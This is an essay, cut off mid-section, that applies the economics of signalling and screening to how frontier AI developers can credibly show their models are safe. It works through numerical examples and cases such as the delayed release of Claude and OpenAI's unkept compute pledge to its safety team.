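# Proving an AI model is safe: signalling by developers, screening by buyers, and who bears the cost

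## What outsiders cannot see, and two ways to close the gap

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each knows far more about the safety of its own models than the regulators, customers, investors and insurers who have to judge it from outside. Economists call this asymmetric information. George Akerlof, Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics for work on it, mostly on used cars, job applicants and insurance. That work offers two remedies. In signalling, the developer takes visible action from which outsiders infer that it is careful. In screening, outsiders set terms or run tests that sort careful developers from careless ones.

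### What a developer knows

Developers know more than outsiders about a model well before it goes on sale. A developer tests a model repeatedly during training, but outsiders see only the results it chooses to publish. The developer also knows which tests it left out, what it changed after a bad result, and what data and methods went into training. It knows whether its own staff already use a more capable model that outsiders haven't heard of, and how well it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It also knows how many people and how much computing power it assigned to safety rather than to its next product.

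A developer's safety investment includes the people, computing power and money it devotes to making its models safe, as well as the revenue it gives up to do so. A company can spend heavily on methods that do not work, so outsiders would still be unsure how safe its models are even if it published its full safety budget.

Customers also cannot reliably judge a model's safety by using it. Suppose one model fails dangerously once in 100,000 uses and another once in 10 million. A customer who uses the worse model 1,000 times still has about a 99% chance of seeing no dangerous failure. To say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100,000, the customer would need roughly 300,000 uses without a dangerous failure, and those uses would have to resemble the ones in which failures happen. A developer that can pool the records of all its customers is much better placed to estimate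 the rate. Some failures also come late. For example, a flaw in software that a model wrote may do no harm until an attacker finds it months later.

Employers face a milder version of this problem. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, began from the fact that an employer does not know how productive an applicant is when hiring, and may not find out soon afterwards because the job takes time to learn. Spence likened hiring to buying a lottery ticket. Learning the truth later is of limited help to someone who has to set terms now. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, made the same point about insurers who discover a customer's risk only after selling the policy.

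### Type, effort and the safety of the model

The question "Is this developer safe?" can be about the developer's type, its current effort, or the model itself. People often treat evidence about one as evidence about another.

A developer's type is its lasting competence and priorities, and corresponds to a worker's ability or a driver's accident risk. The worked examples below use two types, a careful developer and a careless one. The careful developer's models are safer, but outsiders cannot tell the two developers apart.

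Effort is what the developer is doing now, and it can change after outsiders have judged it. A company might win approval in January for its good record and halve its testing team in June. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's Nobel prize, mentions both hidden type, as when a borrower knows more than the lender about his own creditworthiness, and hidden effort, as when a tenant farmer knows more than the landlord about how hard he works. Hidden effort needs a different remedy from hidden type. In *The Economics of Information in a World of Disinformation*, a survey of the field, Stiglitz and Kosenko (2024) explain that where buyers cannot see effort, a reputation keeps a seller honest only if prices stay above costs, because the seller then fears losing that margin. A developer with little profit to lose would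 have less reason to keep up its effort, however carefully outsiders had vetted it at the start.

A developer may not know how safe its own model is, and even a careful developer can release a dangerous one through bad luck. Most of the theory assumes that the informed party knows the truth, which is a strong assumption for a technology whose makers are still working out how to test it. Stiglitz and Kosenko allow for exceptions, such as life insurance, where the company may understand what predicts a long life better than its customers do. Something similar could happen in AI if, say, a government laboratory with expertise in biological weapons could judge better than the developer what a model could help someone build.

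Stiglitz (1975), in *The Theory of "Screening," Education, and the Distribution of Income*, observed that people who are unsure of their own ability and dislike risk may prefer to pass as average rather than take a test that could label them below average. A developer that does not know how safe its model is has the same reason to avoid an outside test. Its reluctance is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the developer is hiding a known problem.

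### The market for lemons

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed what the gap can do to a market if nobody closes it. ("Lemon" is American slang for a defective car.) The same argument applies to AI. Suppose half of all developers are careful and half careless, and customers would pay $100 for a licence to a careful developer's model and $40 for a careless one's. Suppose also that the careful developer needs at least $80 to cover its costs, including its safety investment, and the careless developer needs $30. If customers could tell the two apart, both would sell and everyone would gain.

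Customers cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, so they offer no more than the average value, $70. Careful developers would lose $10 on every licence at that price, so they leave the market. Customers then realise that only careless developers remain, and will pay at most $40.

If a share λ of developers is careless, customers will pay up to 100 − 60λ dollars. A careful developer stays only if that is at least 80 dollars, which means no more than a third of developers can be careless. In Akerlof's own numerical example, trade stops entirely. Car quality runs evenly from 0 to 2, and buyers value any given car at one and a half times what it is worth to its owner. At a price p, only owners whose cars are worth less than p will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2, which buyers value at three quarters of p. Buyers therefore won't pay p, whatever p is, and no car is sold,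 although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

Taken literally, this is a poor description of AI, where customers have kept buying. Another survey, *Silver Signals* (Riley, 2001), gives a simplified version of the lemons model that helps explain why. In it, the amount of trade that survives depends on how large the gains from trade are relative to the differences in quality. People get a lot out of a capable AI model, so they will accept a good deal of uncertainty about its safety.

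Akerlof's point about who benefits from good quality seems more relevant. When buyers judge each seller by the average, most of the return on one seller's quality goes to sellers as a group rather than to that seller. A careful developer can then cut its safety investment instead of leaving the market, since customers were not paying for it.

Reputation should help here. Riley points out that a lemons market can persist only where building a reputation for honesty costs too much, which in developed economies happens mainly where each seller trades rarely. Spence likewise confined the 1973 model to people who enter the market too rarely to invest in a reputation. Frontier developers are few and sell every day, so they have more to gain from a good reputation than someone selling a single car. But Stiglitz and Kosenko note that reputation disciplines a seller only if buyers observe outcomes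 precisely enough. Customers notice outages and wrong answers, but they will mostly not notice the difference between one catastrophe in 100,000 uses and one in 10 million, so reputation is probably least effective at preventing catastrophes.

Giving customers better information also has limits. In Akerlof's market, the buyer of a bad car bears the loss. A dangerous AI model can injure people who never bought it, and even a perfectly informed customer has little reason to pay extra to protect them.

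### Signalling and screening

A careful developer cannot close the gap just by announcing that it is careful, because a careless developer can just as easily say the same. Akerlof listed several institutions that work better than a seller's word: guarantees, which leave the risk with the seller; brand names, which let disappointed customers retaliate by buying less in future; and licences, such as those for doctors, which certify some level of proficiency. Economists later divided such arrangements by who acts first.

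*Sorting Out the Differences Between Signaling and Screening Models* (Stiglitz and Weiss, 1990) distinguishes the two by who moves first. In a signalling game, the informed party moves first by choosing an action that outsiders then interpret, while in a screening game the uninformed party moves first. A developer is signalling when it voluntarily delays a launch for three months of extra testing. An insurer is screening when it offers several policies and sees which one each developer picks.

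Spence used "signal" for observable characteristics that a person can change, such as education, and "index" for fixed ones, such as age. For an AI developer, spending on safety is a potential signal and the founding date is an index. Spence's idea depends on the signal costing less for those who have the quality in question than for those who lack it.

Screening comes in two forms that have little in common beyond the order of moves. In self-selection, the outsider offers a choice of terms, and each type of developer picks the terms that reveal its type. Rothschild and Stiglitz took the phrase from Salop and Salop and applied it to insurers that get low-risk customers to identify themselves by accepting less cover. In inspection, the outsider examines or tests the product or the firm directly. Stiglitz's 1975 definition of screening, the identification of qualities, was broad enough to include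 inspection, and one of his examples was a machine for sorting eggs, which make no choices. Self-selection works only through the developer's choices, so it needs terms that a careless developer would prefer to avoid. Inspection has no such requirement, but it needs a test that measures the right thing.

A test can serve as either signalling or screening. Stiglitz and Kosenko imagine an examination that anyone could pass with enough effort. If it is hard enough, people of low ability will decide that the reward isn't worth the effort, so passing becomes a costly signal, one that requires preparation as well as a fee. A demanding safety evaluation of an AI model might work in the same way. A developer that seeks it out unprompted is signalling, but if a regulator or a large customer requires it, that outsider is screening, even though the test and the work of passing it are the same.

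The terms took time to settle, and the papers usually credited with them don't all fit today's definitions. Spence's 1973 paper is the source of signalling theory, but Riley remarks that it left the timing of moves vague. Stiglitz's 1975 paper has "screening" in its title, but according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences it dealt with what economists now call signalling. A year later, Rothschild and Stiglitz gave the uninformed insurers the first move, and their paper is the model for screening in today's sense. Spence's 1981 survey chapter, *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, still treated the two as one family of models that went by either name. Riley reports that early writers used the terms almost interchangeably and that distinguishing them by who moves first became common only later. Andrew Weiss, Stiglitz's co-author in 1990, has since used "sorting" to cover both.

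Stiglitz and Weiss found that the order of moves can change the outcome. In their signalling games every contract breaks even, whereas in their screening games some contracts can make a profit while others make a loss. But if the types differ in their costs in roughly the way Spence required, and some technical conditions hold, every contract in the screening game also breaks even, and the game's possible outcomes are a subset of those in the corresponding signalling game. For judging AI developers, then, who moved first may matter less than whether careful and careless developers face different costs.

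### What each outsider has to decide

A regulator decides whether to permit a model, or on what conditions. An average across developers is of little use here, since a regulator that admits every developer because most are careful also admits the careless ones. The regulator also has to count harm to people who are not customers. It has the advantage of setting its terms alone. Stiglitz and Kosenko explain that screening is simpler for a monopolist than for competing firms, because no rival can undercut the choices it offers. A government is in a similar position, at least as long as developers cannot easily take their business to another country.

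A customer decides whether to buy, and for which tasks. A hospital that wants help with diagnoses needs much stronger evidence than someone who wants help with emails. Both care about how the model behaves in their own use of it, and may care little about the developer's general character unless they are signing a long contract.

An investor who has doubts can still fund the company at a lower price, while a regulator can only say yes or no. The investor's money will mostly pay for models that do not exist yet and so cannot be tested, which makes the developer's type and future effort matter more to the investor than the safety of the current model. Investors also care about safety only to the extent that failures would lose the company money through lawsuits, bans or lost sales. Spending that reassures a regulator may therefore worry an investor, who sees it as revenue the company has given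 up.

### Moving first is not the same as paying

Stiglitz argued in 1975 that the cost of screening tends to fall on the people being screened, so the definitions of signalling and screening do not settle who pays for each. An employer that pays to find out which workers are best can profit from the information only while it stays secret. Once it gets out, rival employers bid up the good workers' wages until the first employer gains nothing from what it learned. Employers therefore spend little on finding out, and able workers pay to have their ability certified. An insurer that commissioned its own tests of AI models would lose its advantage in the same way once competitors could see which developers it had offered a low premium.

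The party that pays for proof of safety may not be the one that ultimately bears the cost, either. Suppose a regulator moves first by ordering a safety test, and the developer pays the laboratory. The developer may then raise its prices, so that its customers bear part of the cost, or accept a lower profit, so that its investors do. Similarly, a developer that signals safety by delaying a launch may recover some of the lost revenue from customers who will pay more for a model they trust. Economists call the final distribution of a cost its incidence. The order of moves does not determine incidence, which depends on how much competition each side faces and on who can walk away from a deal.

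## When spending on safety proves anything

A developer may spend heavily on safety because it is careful or because looking careful is worth the money. Outsiders can tell which only if the same spending would not have been worthwhile for a careless developer. In 1973, Spence worked out when this condition holds for workers who use education to show how productive they are. The same reasoning applies to AI developers, although safety investment differs from education in several ways.

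### Spence's workers

Spence's example has one employer and two groups of workers. Workers in one group each produce 1 for the employer, and workers in the other each produce 2. The employer cannot see which group a worker belongs to, but it can see the worker's education, which in this example adds nothing to what anyone produces. Reaching education level y costs a less productive worker y and a more productive worker y/2, counting time and effort as well as fees.

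Suppose the employer believes that anyone with education of at least y* produces 2 and that everyone else produces 1, and pays them accordingly. Education short of y* then doesn't raise a worker's pay, and education beyond y* doesn't raise it further, so every worker chooses either none or exactly y*. A less productive worker gets 1 without education and 2 − y* with it, and so chooses none if y* is more than 1. A more productive worker gets 1 without education and 2 − y*/2 with it, and so chooses y* if it is less than 2. Any y* between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. If y* is 1.5, for example, studying leaves a less productive worker with 0.5 and a more productive one with 1.25, compared with 1 for not studying.

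This is a separating equilibrium, in which the two types act differently, so the employer can tell them apart, and nobody gains by acting differently from how they do now. Spence described a loop in which the employer hires, sees what the new workers produce, revises its beliefs and hires again. With the bar at 1.5, educated workers produce 2 and uneducated ones 1, as the employer expected, so it has no reason to revise its beliefs.

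That loop works less well for AI because dangerous failures are rare. Outsiders could keep believing for years that developers who spend heavily on safety are careful, whether or not they are.

### The same model with AI developers

Suppose being trusted is worth $100 million to a developer, and being known as careless is worth nothing. Each unit of signal costs a careful developer $1 million and a careless one $2 million. Assume for now that the signal doesn't make models safer.

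Suppose outsiders trust any developer whose signal reaches level s, and being trusted is worth 100. Reaching s costs a careless developer 2s and a careful developer s. A careless developer therefore gains nothing by signalling once s reaches 50, while a careful developer is willing to signal up to 100. Any level from 50 to 100 separates them, assuming a careless developer doesn't signal at exactly 50, where it would break even. At the lowest of these levels, the careful developer pays 50 and is left with 50, while the careless developer pays nothing and gets nothing.

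The careful developer might have done better if nobody had signalled. If a share p of developers is careful and outsiders value all of them at the average, each gets 100p. When more than half of developers are careful, that is more than the 50 a careful developer gets with signalling. Likewise, Spence's more productive workers could gain from signalling only if they were a minority. When the two groups were of equal size, everyone would have been better off without signalling, on a uniform wage of 1.5.

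The cheapest separating signal costs the careful developer 100 times the ratio of its own unit cost to the careless developer's.

| Unit cost, careful | Unit cost, careless | Levels that separate | Careful developer's lowest bill | Careful developer prefers no signalling if the careful share is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 25 to 100 | 25 | 75% |
| 1 | 2 | 50 to 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100 to 200 | 50 | 50% |
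| 1 | 1.25 | 80 to 100 | 80 | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | 100 only | 100 | 0% |

Halving both costs saves the careful developer nothing, because the lowest workable bar doubles. When the costs are equal, a careless developer stays out only if the bar is at 100, and a careful developer that meets that bar has spent the full value of being trusted. It ends up with 0, the same as if outsiders had thought it careless, so separation yields no gain however large the sums involved.

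The cost-difference condition is the requirement that a signal cost the careless developer more than the careful one. Economists call its general form single crossing, because the curves showing the two types' trade-offs between reward and signal cross only once. *Signalling*, a textbook chapter by Rasmusen (2005), likewise explains that education would fail as a signal if it cost everyone the same, because the less able would copy the more able.

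A cost difference is necessary but not always enough to separate careful developers from careless ones. Spence pointed out that if workers could get only 1 or 3 units of education, one unit would not set the productive workers apart and three would cost them too much. AI developers could face the same problem if their only signals were a token gesture of 40 units and a long pause of 110. A careless developer would copy the gesture, and a careful one would refuse the pause.

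### Where the bar settles

The model is equally consistent with a bar of 50 and a bar of 90. If outsiders expect 90, careful developers will spend 90 and careless ones will spend nothing. Outsiders will then conclude that their standard was right, even though the extra 40 does not improve the sorting.

Spence showed that the bar can differ even between groups with the same abilities and the same costs. If employers can see whether an applicant is a man or a woman, the bar could settle at 1.1 for men and 1.9 for women. Outsiders might likewise expect 55 from American AI developers and 95 from Chinese ones. Careful American developers would then keep 45 and careful Chinese developers 5, and outsiders would never see evidence that their expectations were unfair.

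It is also possible for every developer to spend on safety and for outsiders to learn nothing from it. Suppose half of developers are careful, and outsiders assume that any developer without a safety programme of 20 units is careless. Outsiders value a developer that has one at the average, 50. The careless developer pays 40 for its programme and keeps 10, which is more than the 0 it would get without one. The careful developer pays 20 and keeps 30. Both pay, so outsiders can't tell them apart, and either would lose by stopping. This is a pooling equilibrium, and with these numbers it can hold at any level up to 25 units. It doesn't require a difference in costs. If a unit cost both developers 1, it could hold at any level up to 50. Spence concluded that a job requirement can persist even though it conveys no information. If every frontier developer has a safety team and a published safety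 policy, those could be requirements of the same kind.

If most developers are careful, they would be better off if nobody signalled, but that arrangement is fragile, according to an argument that Rasmusen takes from the economists Cho and Kreps. Suppose 80% of developers are careful, nobody signals, and outsiders value each developer at 80. One developer unexpectedly sends a signal that would cost a careful developer 15 and a careless one 30. Even if outsiders then trusted it completely and valued it at 100, a careless developer would end up with 70, less than the 80 it had before. A careful developer could end up with 85. Outsiders should therefore infer that the developer who signalled is careful.

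As more careful developers follow, outsiders start to suspect those that have not. A careless developer that would now be worth 0 without spending will pay 30 to be worth 100, so the spending needed to prove safety has to rise to 50, the lowest level that careless developers won't imitate. Careful developers end up with 50 each instead of 80, although none of them made a mistake.

### Why safety might cost a careful developer less

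Spence assumed the cost difference, which is plausible for education because able students tend to find courses easier. Whether it is plausible for safety investment depends on the signal.

A safety budget is a poor signal because spending a million dollars costs a careless developer as much as a careful one. That puts it in the bottom row of the table unless the developers differ in some other way. A test result is more promising. Suppose outside experts attack a model for 1,000 hours without getting it to help them build a weapon. A careful developer with experienced staff may have to fix two flaws before its model can pass, while a careless one may have to fix forty. Passing therefore costs less for developers who are more careful, which is the quality outsiders care about, much as a difficult exam takes less work for a stronger student.

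Delaying a launch is harder to classify. If both developers' models would sell equally well, a three-month delay costs them the same revenue. If customers prefer the careful developer's model, that developer loses more revenue, whereas a signal of safety should cost it less. Delay does cost the careful developer less if it needs cash less urgently or would have spent those months testing anyway.

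A careful developer may also gain more from being trusted, so a signal can separate careful developers from careless ones even when it costs both the same. Suppose trust brings in 25 a year from next year onwards. A developer that discounts the future at 10% a year values this at 250, while one that discounts it at 50% values it at 50. Any upfront expense between 50 and 250 will separate the patient developer from the impatient one, but patience is an imperfect guide to care. A company that takes risks to win a race may be very patient if it expects enormous profits for decades afterwards.

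Developers with more to lose have another reason to invest in safety. Suppose a safety programme costs 50 and cuts the chance of a ruinous accident by three percentage points. A developer whose business is worth 1,000 avoids 30 in expected losses, so the programme's net cost is 20. A developer worth 100 avoids only 3, so its net cost is 47. This reasoning applies only to accidents that would ruin the developer, and it doesn't count harm to anyone else.

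Trust may also be worth less to a careless developer because it expects to be found out. If it has a 50% chance of being exposed before it earns anything from trust, trust is worth 50 to it rather than 100, so only the careful developer will pay for a signal that costs them both between 50 and 100. Warranties use the same difference directly. But the chance of exposure may be close to zero for failures that outsiders rarely see.

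### Wealth instead of care

Heavy spending may show only that a developer is rich, in which case outsiders learn about safety only to the extent that rich developers tend to be careful. Suppose a unit of signal costs a rich developer 1 and a poor one 2, because the rich developer can raise money more cheaply. If 70% of rich developers and 40% of poor ones are careful, outsiders should value a big spender at 70 and everyone else at 40. The reward for spending shrinks from 100 to 30, so a threshold of 15 units, which would cost a poor developer 30, is enough to keep poor developers out. Careless rich developers all meet the threshold too, while outsiders judge a careful poor developer more likely than not to be careless.

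In his 1981 survey chapter, Spence treated this as a question of degree. Education is a stronger signal the faster expected ability falls as the cost of schooling rises. Able people whose schooling is expensive, for example because their families have little money, can lose a lot when employers rely on education. In AI, the losers would be small companies and university laboratories that are very careful but cannot pay for a large safety department.

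Some expenses are so large relative to the reward that nobody would take them on to signal. Spence's 1973 example was owning a house, which a lender may notice, though hardly anyone buys a house just to impress a lender. Reserving a large cluster of chips for safety research may be similar for a start-up. Outsiders already know the company is small, so they would learn nothing more from seeing that it has no such cluster.

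Even if the developers that spend most on safety had the fewest accidents, the data would not easily show why. Spence's 1981 chapter compares three explanations of why educated workers produce more: education reveals who is productive, it makes people productive, or it rations the productive jobs to those who can study most easily. All three fit the same data. Similarly, careful developers might choose to spend more, the spending might work, or hospitals and banks, which supervise their use of AI closely, might buy only from companies with large safety departments. Telling these explanations apart requires cases that rarely occur by themselves, such as a careless developer that spends heavily or a careful one that spends little. A law that made every developer spend the same amount would produce some of these cases.

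### How safety investment differs from a degree

Education in Spence's example is useless except as a signal, but safety work can improve the product. Spence allowed for this, and warned that if education is too productive relative to its cost, everyone will get it and it may stop signalling anything. Suppose each unit of safety work brings either developer 1.5 in extra sales. The careful developer now gains 0.5 on every unit, while the careless developer loses 0.5 and so would do at most 200 units to be trusted. A careful developer that does more than 200 units proves that it is careful and profits from the work. Rasmusen likewise observes that education can separate able workers from others even if it costs the able workers nothing or benefits them, as long as it costs the others something.

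If each unit instead brought in 2.5, both developers would do the work, and outsiders would learn nothing about either. Training a model to follow instructions reliably is probably an example. It makes the model safer in some respects and much easier to sell, so a careless developer has a strong reason to do it too.

Money that careful developers spend to prove themselves is wasted if it does nothing else, but safety work can also protect bystanders, which customers alone would not pay for. Competition to look careful might therefore bring investment in safety closer to what society needs. Spence's 1981 chapter includes a similar case, in which the reward for signalling gives people the right incentive to get a productive education. Distinguishing careful developers from careless ones can also be valuable if it leads to better decisions. A hospital that learns which developers are careful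 can avoid the others, while a games studio may be happy with either. The benefit of these better decisions still has to exceed what developers spend on producing the information.

A worker's productivity in Spence's example is also fixed, whereas a developer can meet the required level of spending and then cut back. Once it has spent its 50, the money is gone whatever it does next, so the expense does not restrain it later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a related problem between two rival states, one of which knows whether it is itself restrained or aggressive while the other does not. If the first state gains a decisive advantage from powerful AI, it must choose whether to exploit it, and its payoff from doing so depends on both its type and the signal it sent. The signal can therefore change the state's later conduct as well as reveal its type. Giving an outside body a veto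 over launches might have such an effect on a company, but a finished research programme would not.

Finally, spending can rise without safety rising, even if the methods work. A developer may double its testing staff because its new model is far more capable, and still release something more dangerous than before. A sudden increase in spending may also mean that the developer has found a serious flaw. Or the developer may have moved its reliability engineers into a department called "safety", which costs almost nothing and which a careless developer can do as easily as a careful one.

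### When imitation becomes cheap

Job applications show what can happen to a signal when AI makes it easy to copy. On Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short jobs, workers apply with a price and a written proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how closely proposals for coding jobs matched the job descriptions. Before language models were widely used, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because workers who tailored their proposals better tended to put more effort into the application, and those who put in more effort were more likely to complete the job.

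After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailored applications fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job. Galdin and Silbert could check this because the platform recorded whether jobs were completed. Outsiders have no comparable record of whether AI developers that spend more on safety have fewer catastrophes.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied the same platform around April 2023, when it gave some workers a tool that wrote a tailored proposal at one click. In a sample of 5.8 million bids, the correlation between tailoring and hearing back from the employer fell by 52%. Workers whose earlier proposals were the least tailored improved the most, which narrowed the differences that employers had relied on. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, and the correlation also fell for proposals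 written without it. Workers who still wrote their own proposals lost much of the benefit of tailoring them.

Employers turned to reputation scores instead, and the correlation between those scores and callbacks rose by 22%. The scores may be a poor substitute, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that what employers could otherwise observe about workers, including their reputation on the platform, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

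How much harm this did is less clear. Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without any written signal and found that employers would hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages after the tool arrived. Their data cover only the first five months, and totals can stay the same while different people get the jobs, so the two results are compatible. Still, the simulation is weaker evidence than an observed change would be.

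In theory, a signal can become more expensive before it stops working. In the developer example, suppose AI cuts the careless developer's unit cost from 2 to 1.25 and leaves the careful developer's at 1. The lowest workable bar rises from 50 to 80, and the careful developer pays the difference. Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, find the same pattern in a model where workers can buy AI output and pass it off as their own. Employers can still work out everyone's ability, but the weaker workers' purchases raise the standard, and unless AI is very cheap, the most able workers work harder than they did before it existed. If the output has no value except as a signal, as with a student's essay, no worker gains from the option to buy it. As the price of AI approaches zero, effort collapses and proving one's ability is no longer worthwhile. The tool on Freelancer.com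 cost nothing extra for workers on qualifying plans, which may be why employers there stopped relying on tailoring instead of demanding more of it.

*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) gives an example in which better AI tools leave everyone correctly sorted but society worse off. The tools make imitation easier, so able applicants have to produce about 17% more to stand out. The extra work and the cost of developing the tools together exceed what the tools save.

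*Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) gives an example in which a professor writes recommendation letters and AI cuts the cost of a strong letter from 4 to 1. The probability that the reader considers a strong letter then falls from 2/3 to 1/6. Students get hired less often, and the professor ends up worse off despite the lower cost, because the professor has no way to promise not to use the AI.

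### What this implies for safety documents

None of these papers covers AI developers, so applying them to safety documents is an inference. Developers publish reports on how they tested a model, and some write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose trust is worth 100 and a convincing safety case costs a careful developer 10, because it describes work already done. A careless developer would have to pay specialists 110 to invent an equally plausible one, so it doesn't try. If a language model can draft either document for 5, readers can no longer tell the two developers apart by the quality of the document. A careful developer that writes every word itself will probably lose credibility too, just as the workers who wrote their own proposals did.

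The comparison is limited because an employer on Freelancer.com faced about 50 bids per job, while a regulator may have only a handful of safety cases to read and can question the people who prepared them. A safety case also contains factual claims, which outsiders can sometimes check. Fluent writing should lose its value faster than test records that others can reproduce.

Vaccari's model includes evidence that AI cannot easily replace, such as a supervised work trial. With enough of it, applicants can prove their ability without any written work. But a partial increase can backfire. In one example, when the minimum capacity for such trials rises from zero to 90% of what full proof would need, a monopoly AI provider switches from helping able applicants stand out to helping weaker ones blend in, so the employer learns less. That result depends on an outside seller choosing its technology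 and prices. It may not apply here, because a frontier developer can write its safety case with its own model.

If outsiders turn to track records instead, as the employers did, established developers will benefit, and a careful newcomer will find it harder to prove itself. Cheap AI could also help by doing the safety work itself. In Cetemen and Ozdenoren's model, sufficiently cheap AI leaves workers better off when its output is valuable in its own right. An AI-run test that finds a real flaw is useful to a developer, careful or careless, as long as the developer then fixes the flaw.

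## Signals that AI developers have sent

Developers have tried to prove that they are careful by doing things that cost more than writing documents. They have delayed launches, promised computing power to safety teams, published reports of their own accidents and halted training. In each case, it matters who bears the cost and when, whether it would have been higher for a careless developer, whether it depends on the developer keeping its word, and whether outsiders can check.

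### Four kinds of cost

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, divided costly signals into four kinds:

- A sunk cost is one that the sender pays now and never gets back, such as the cost of three months of extra testing before a launch.
- An installment cost is one that it will pay later whatever happens, such as a tenth of its computing power every year.
- A tied-hands cost is a contingent cost, which the sender pays only if it breaks its word. A fine for releasing a model that failed a test would be an example.
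- A reducible cost is one that it pays now and can win back by keeping its word, like a refundable deposit.

Quek was writing about threats of war. Until then, political scientists had recognised only sunk and tied-hands costs for such threats. Real signals often combine several kinds of cost. When the United States builds a nuclear base to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost.

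Suppose a developer promises not to release a model until it passes a certain test, and breaking the promise would earn it $30 million. If it has already spent $50 million on testing, it still gains $30 million by breaking the promise. If it would owe a $50 million fine for breaking the promise, it would lose $20 million overall. A $50 million deposit has the same effect as the fine, and nobody has to collect the money afterwards. Five yearly installments of $10 million deter the developer no more than the money already spent on testing, and it may also stop paying them. Quek notes that a sender who could skip installments may also need a tied-hands cost, such as the fine, to be believed.

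### Small costs may add nothing

In December 2017 Quek asked 1,707 American adults, recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, about two imaginary countries in a dispute over territory. Country X threatens war unless Country Z withdraws. Each participant read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

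| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied-hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A cost of 10 made the threat more credible than a cost of 0 for every kind of cost except installments, where the difference could be due to chance. A cost of 2 helped only if it was reducible. For the other three kinds, the average rating was slightly lower than at a cost of 0, though this too could be due to chance. Quek's explanation, which draws on the political scientist James Fearon, is that a sender who chooses a half-hearted signal reveals that it isn't willing to pay for a full one.

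The result for reducible costs is less clear than it looks. At costs of 2 and 10, the ratings for reducible and tied-hands costs are almost the same, as one would expect, because in both cases X ends up poorer only if it backs down. They differ mainly at a cost of 0, where none of the four threats cost anything but the average ratings still ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap must come from the wording or from chance, and it is larger than the effect of a high cost for every kind except reducible. The apparent success of small reducible costs may be partly due to how participants read a sentence about getting back nothing.

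Quek's participants were also judging threats, whereas an AI developer is trying to reassure. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that reassuring is harder than threatening. A state that is willing to fight can often say so without losing much, but a peaceful state that disarms becomes vulnerable even though it is honest. Peaceful states therefore hesitate to disarm, so aggressive states that do the same don't stand out. A state whose power is growing also has reason to behave well while it is weak, which makes its good behaviour weak evidence of what it will do later. Others may also be unable to tell which of its goals led it to cooperate. A careful AI developer has similar problems because it loses customers when it pauses, it may be growing very fast, and outsiders can only guess at its motives.

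### The delayed release of Claude

In 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied Quek's four kinds of cost to AI. It classed public commitments to test models as tied-hands costs, large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs, continued verification of AI systems as an installment cost, and investment in models whose workings people can interpret as a reducible cost. Much of the study was about governments, but one of its three case studies covered companies that build large language models.

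A case study in *Decoding Intentions*, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, discusses the release of Claude. Anthropic had a working version before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but did not release it until March 2023. The study treated the delay as a costly signal that Anthropic did not want to speed up an AI race. It judged the long safety report that OpenAI published with GPT-4 less convincing. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, although she co-wrote the study in her role at CSET.

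Anthropic and its investors lost sales and attention because of the delay. ChatGPT's success suggests that they lost a lot, but few people foresaw that success, so Anthropic probably expected to lose much less. A sender's expected loss is better evidence of its priorities than its actual loss.

A careless company with an equally good chatbot would have given up about the same revenue by waiting, so the delay is evidence of care only if careless companies are more eager for early money. Outsiders could check the release date but not the reason for it. A small company might also wait because it lacks the computing power to serve millions of users or its product needs work. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that not all signals are intentional, and that companies may think about the costs differently from governments.

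### Pledges of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team was to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI and its investors would have paid this installment cost, since chips running safety experiments cannot train or serve products at the same time. A careless developer would have paid just as much per chip. The pledge could therefore distinguish careful developers from careless ones only if careless developers were unwilling to make it, and a developer that does not intend to pay has no reason to refuse.

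OpenAI broke up the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led it, wrote when he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never kept the promise. The company got some bad press but paid no fine. Nobody outside the company could have checked how much computing power the team was getting over the four years.

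Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, it would have covered a shrinking share of the company's computing power. If the total grew tenfold, 20% of the 2023 amount would be only 2% of the new total.

Anthropic has since proposed measurements that outsiders could check. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company allocates its computing power, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well it oversees its AI agents. The company plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. If a developer had promised a share of its computing power, evaluators with this access would know if it fell short.

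### Safety frameworks

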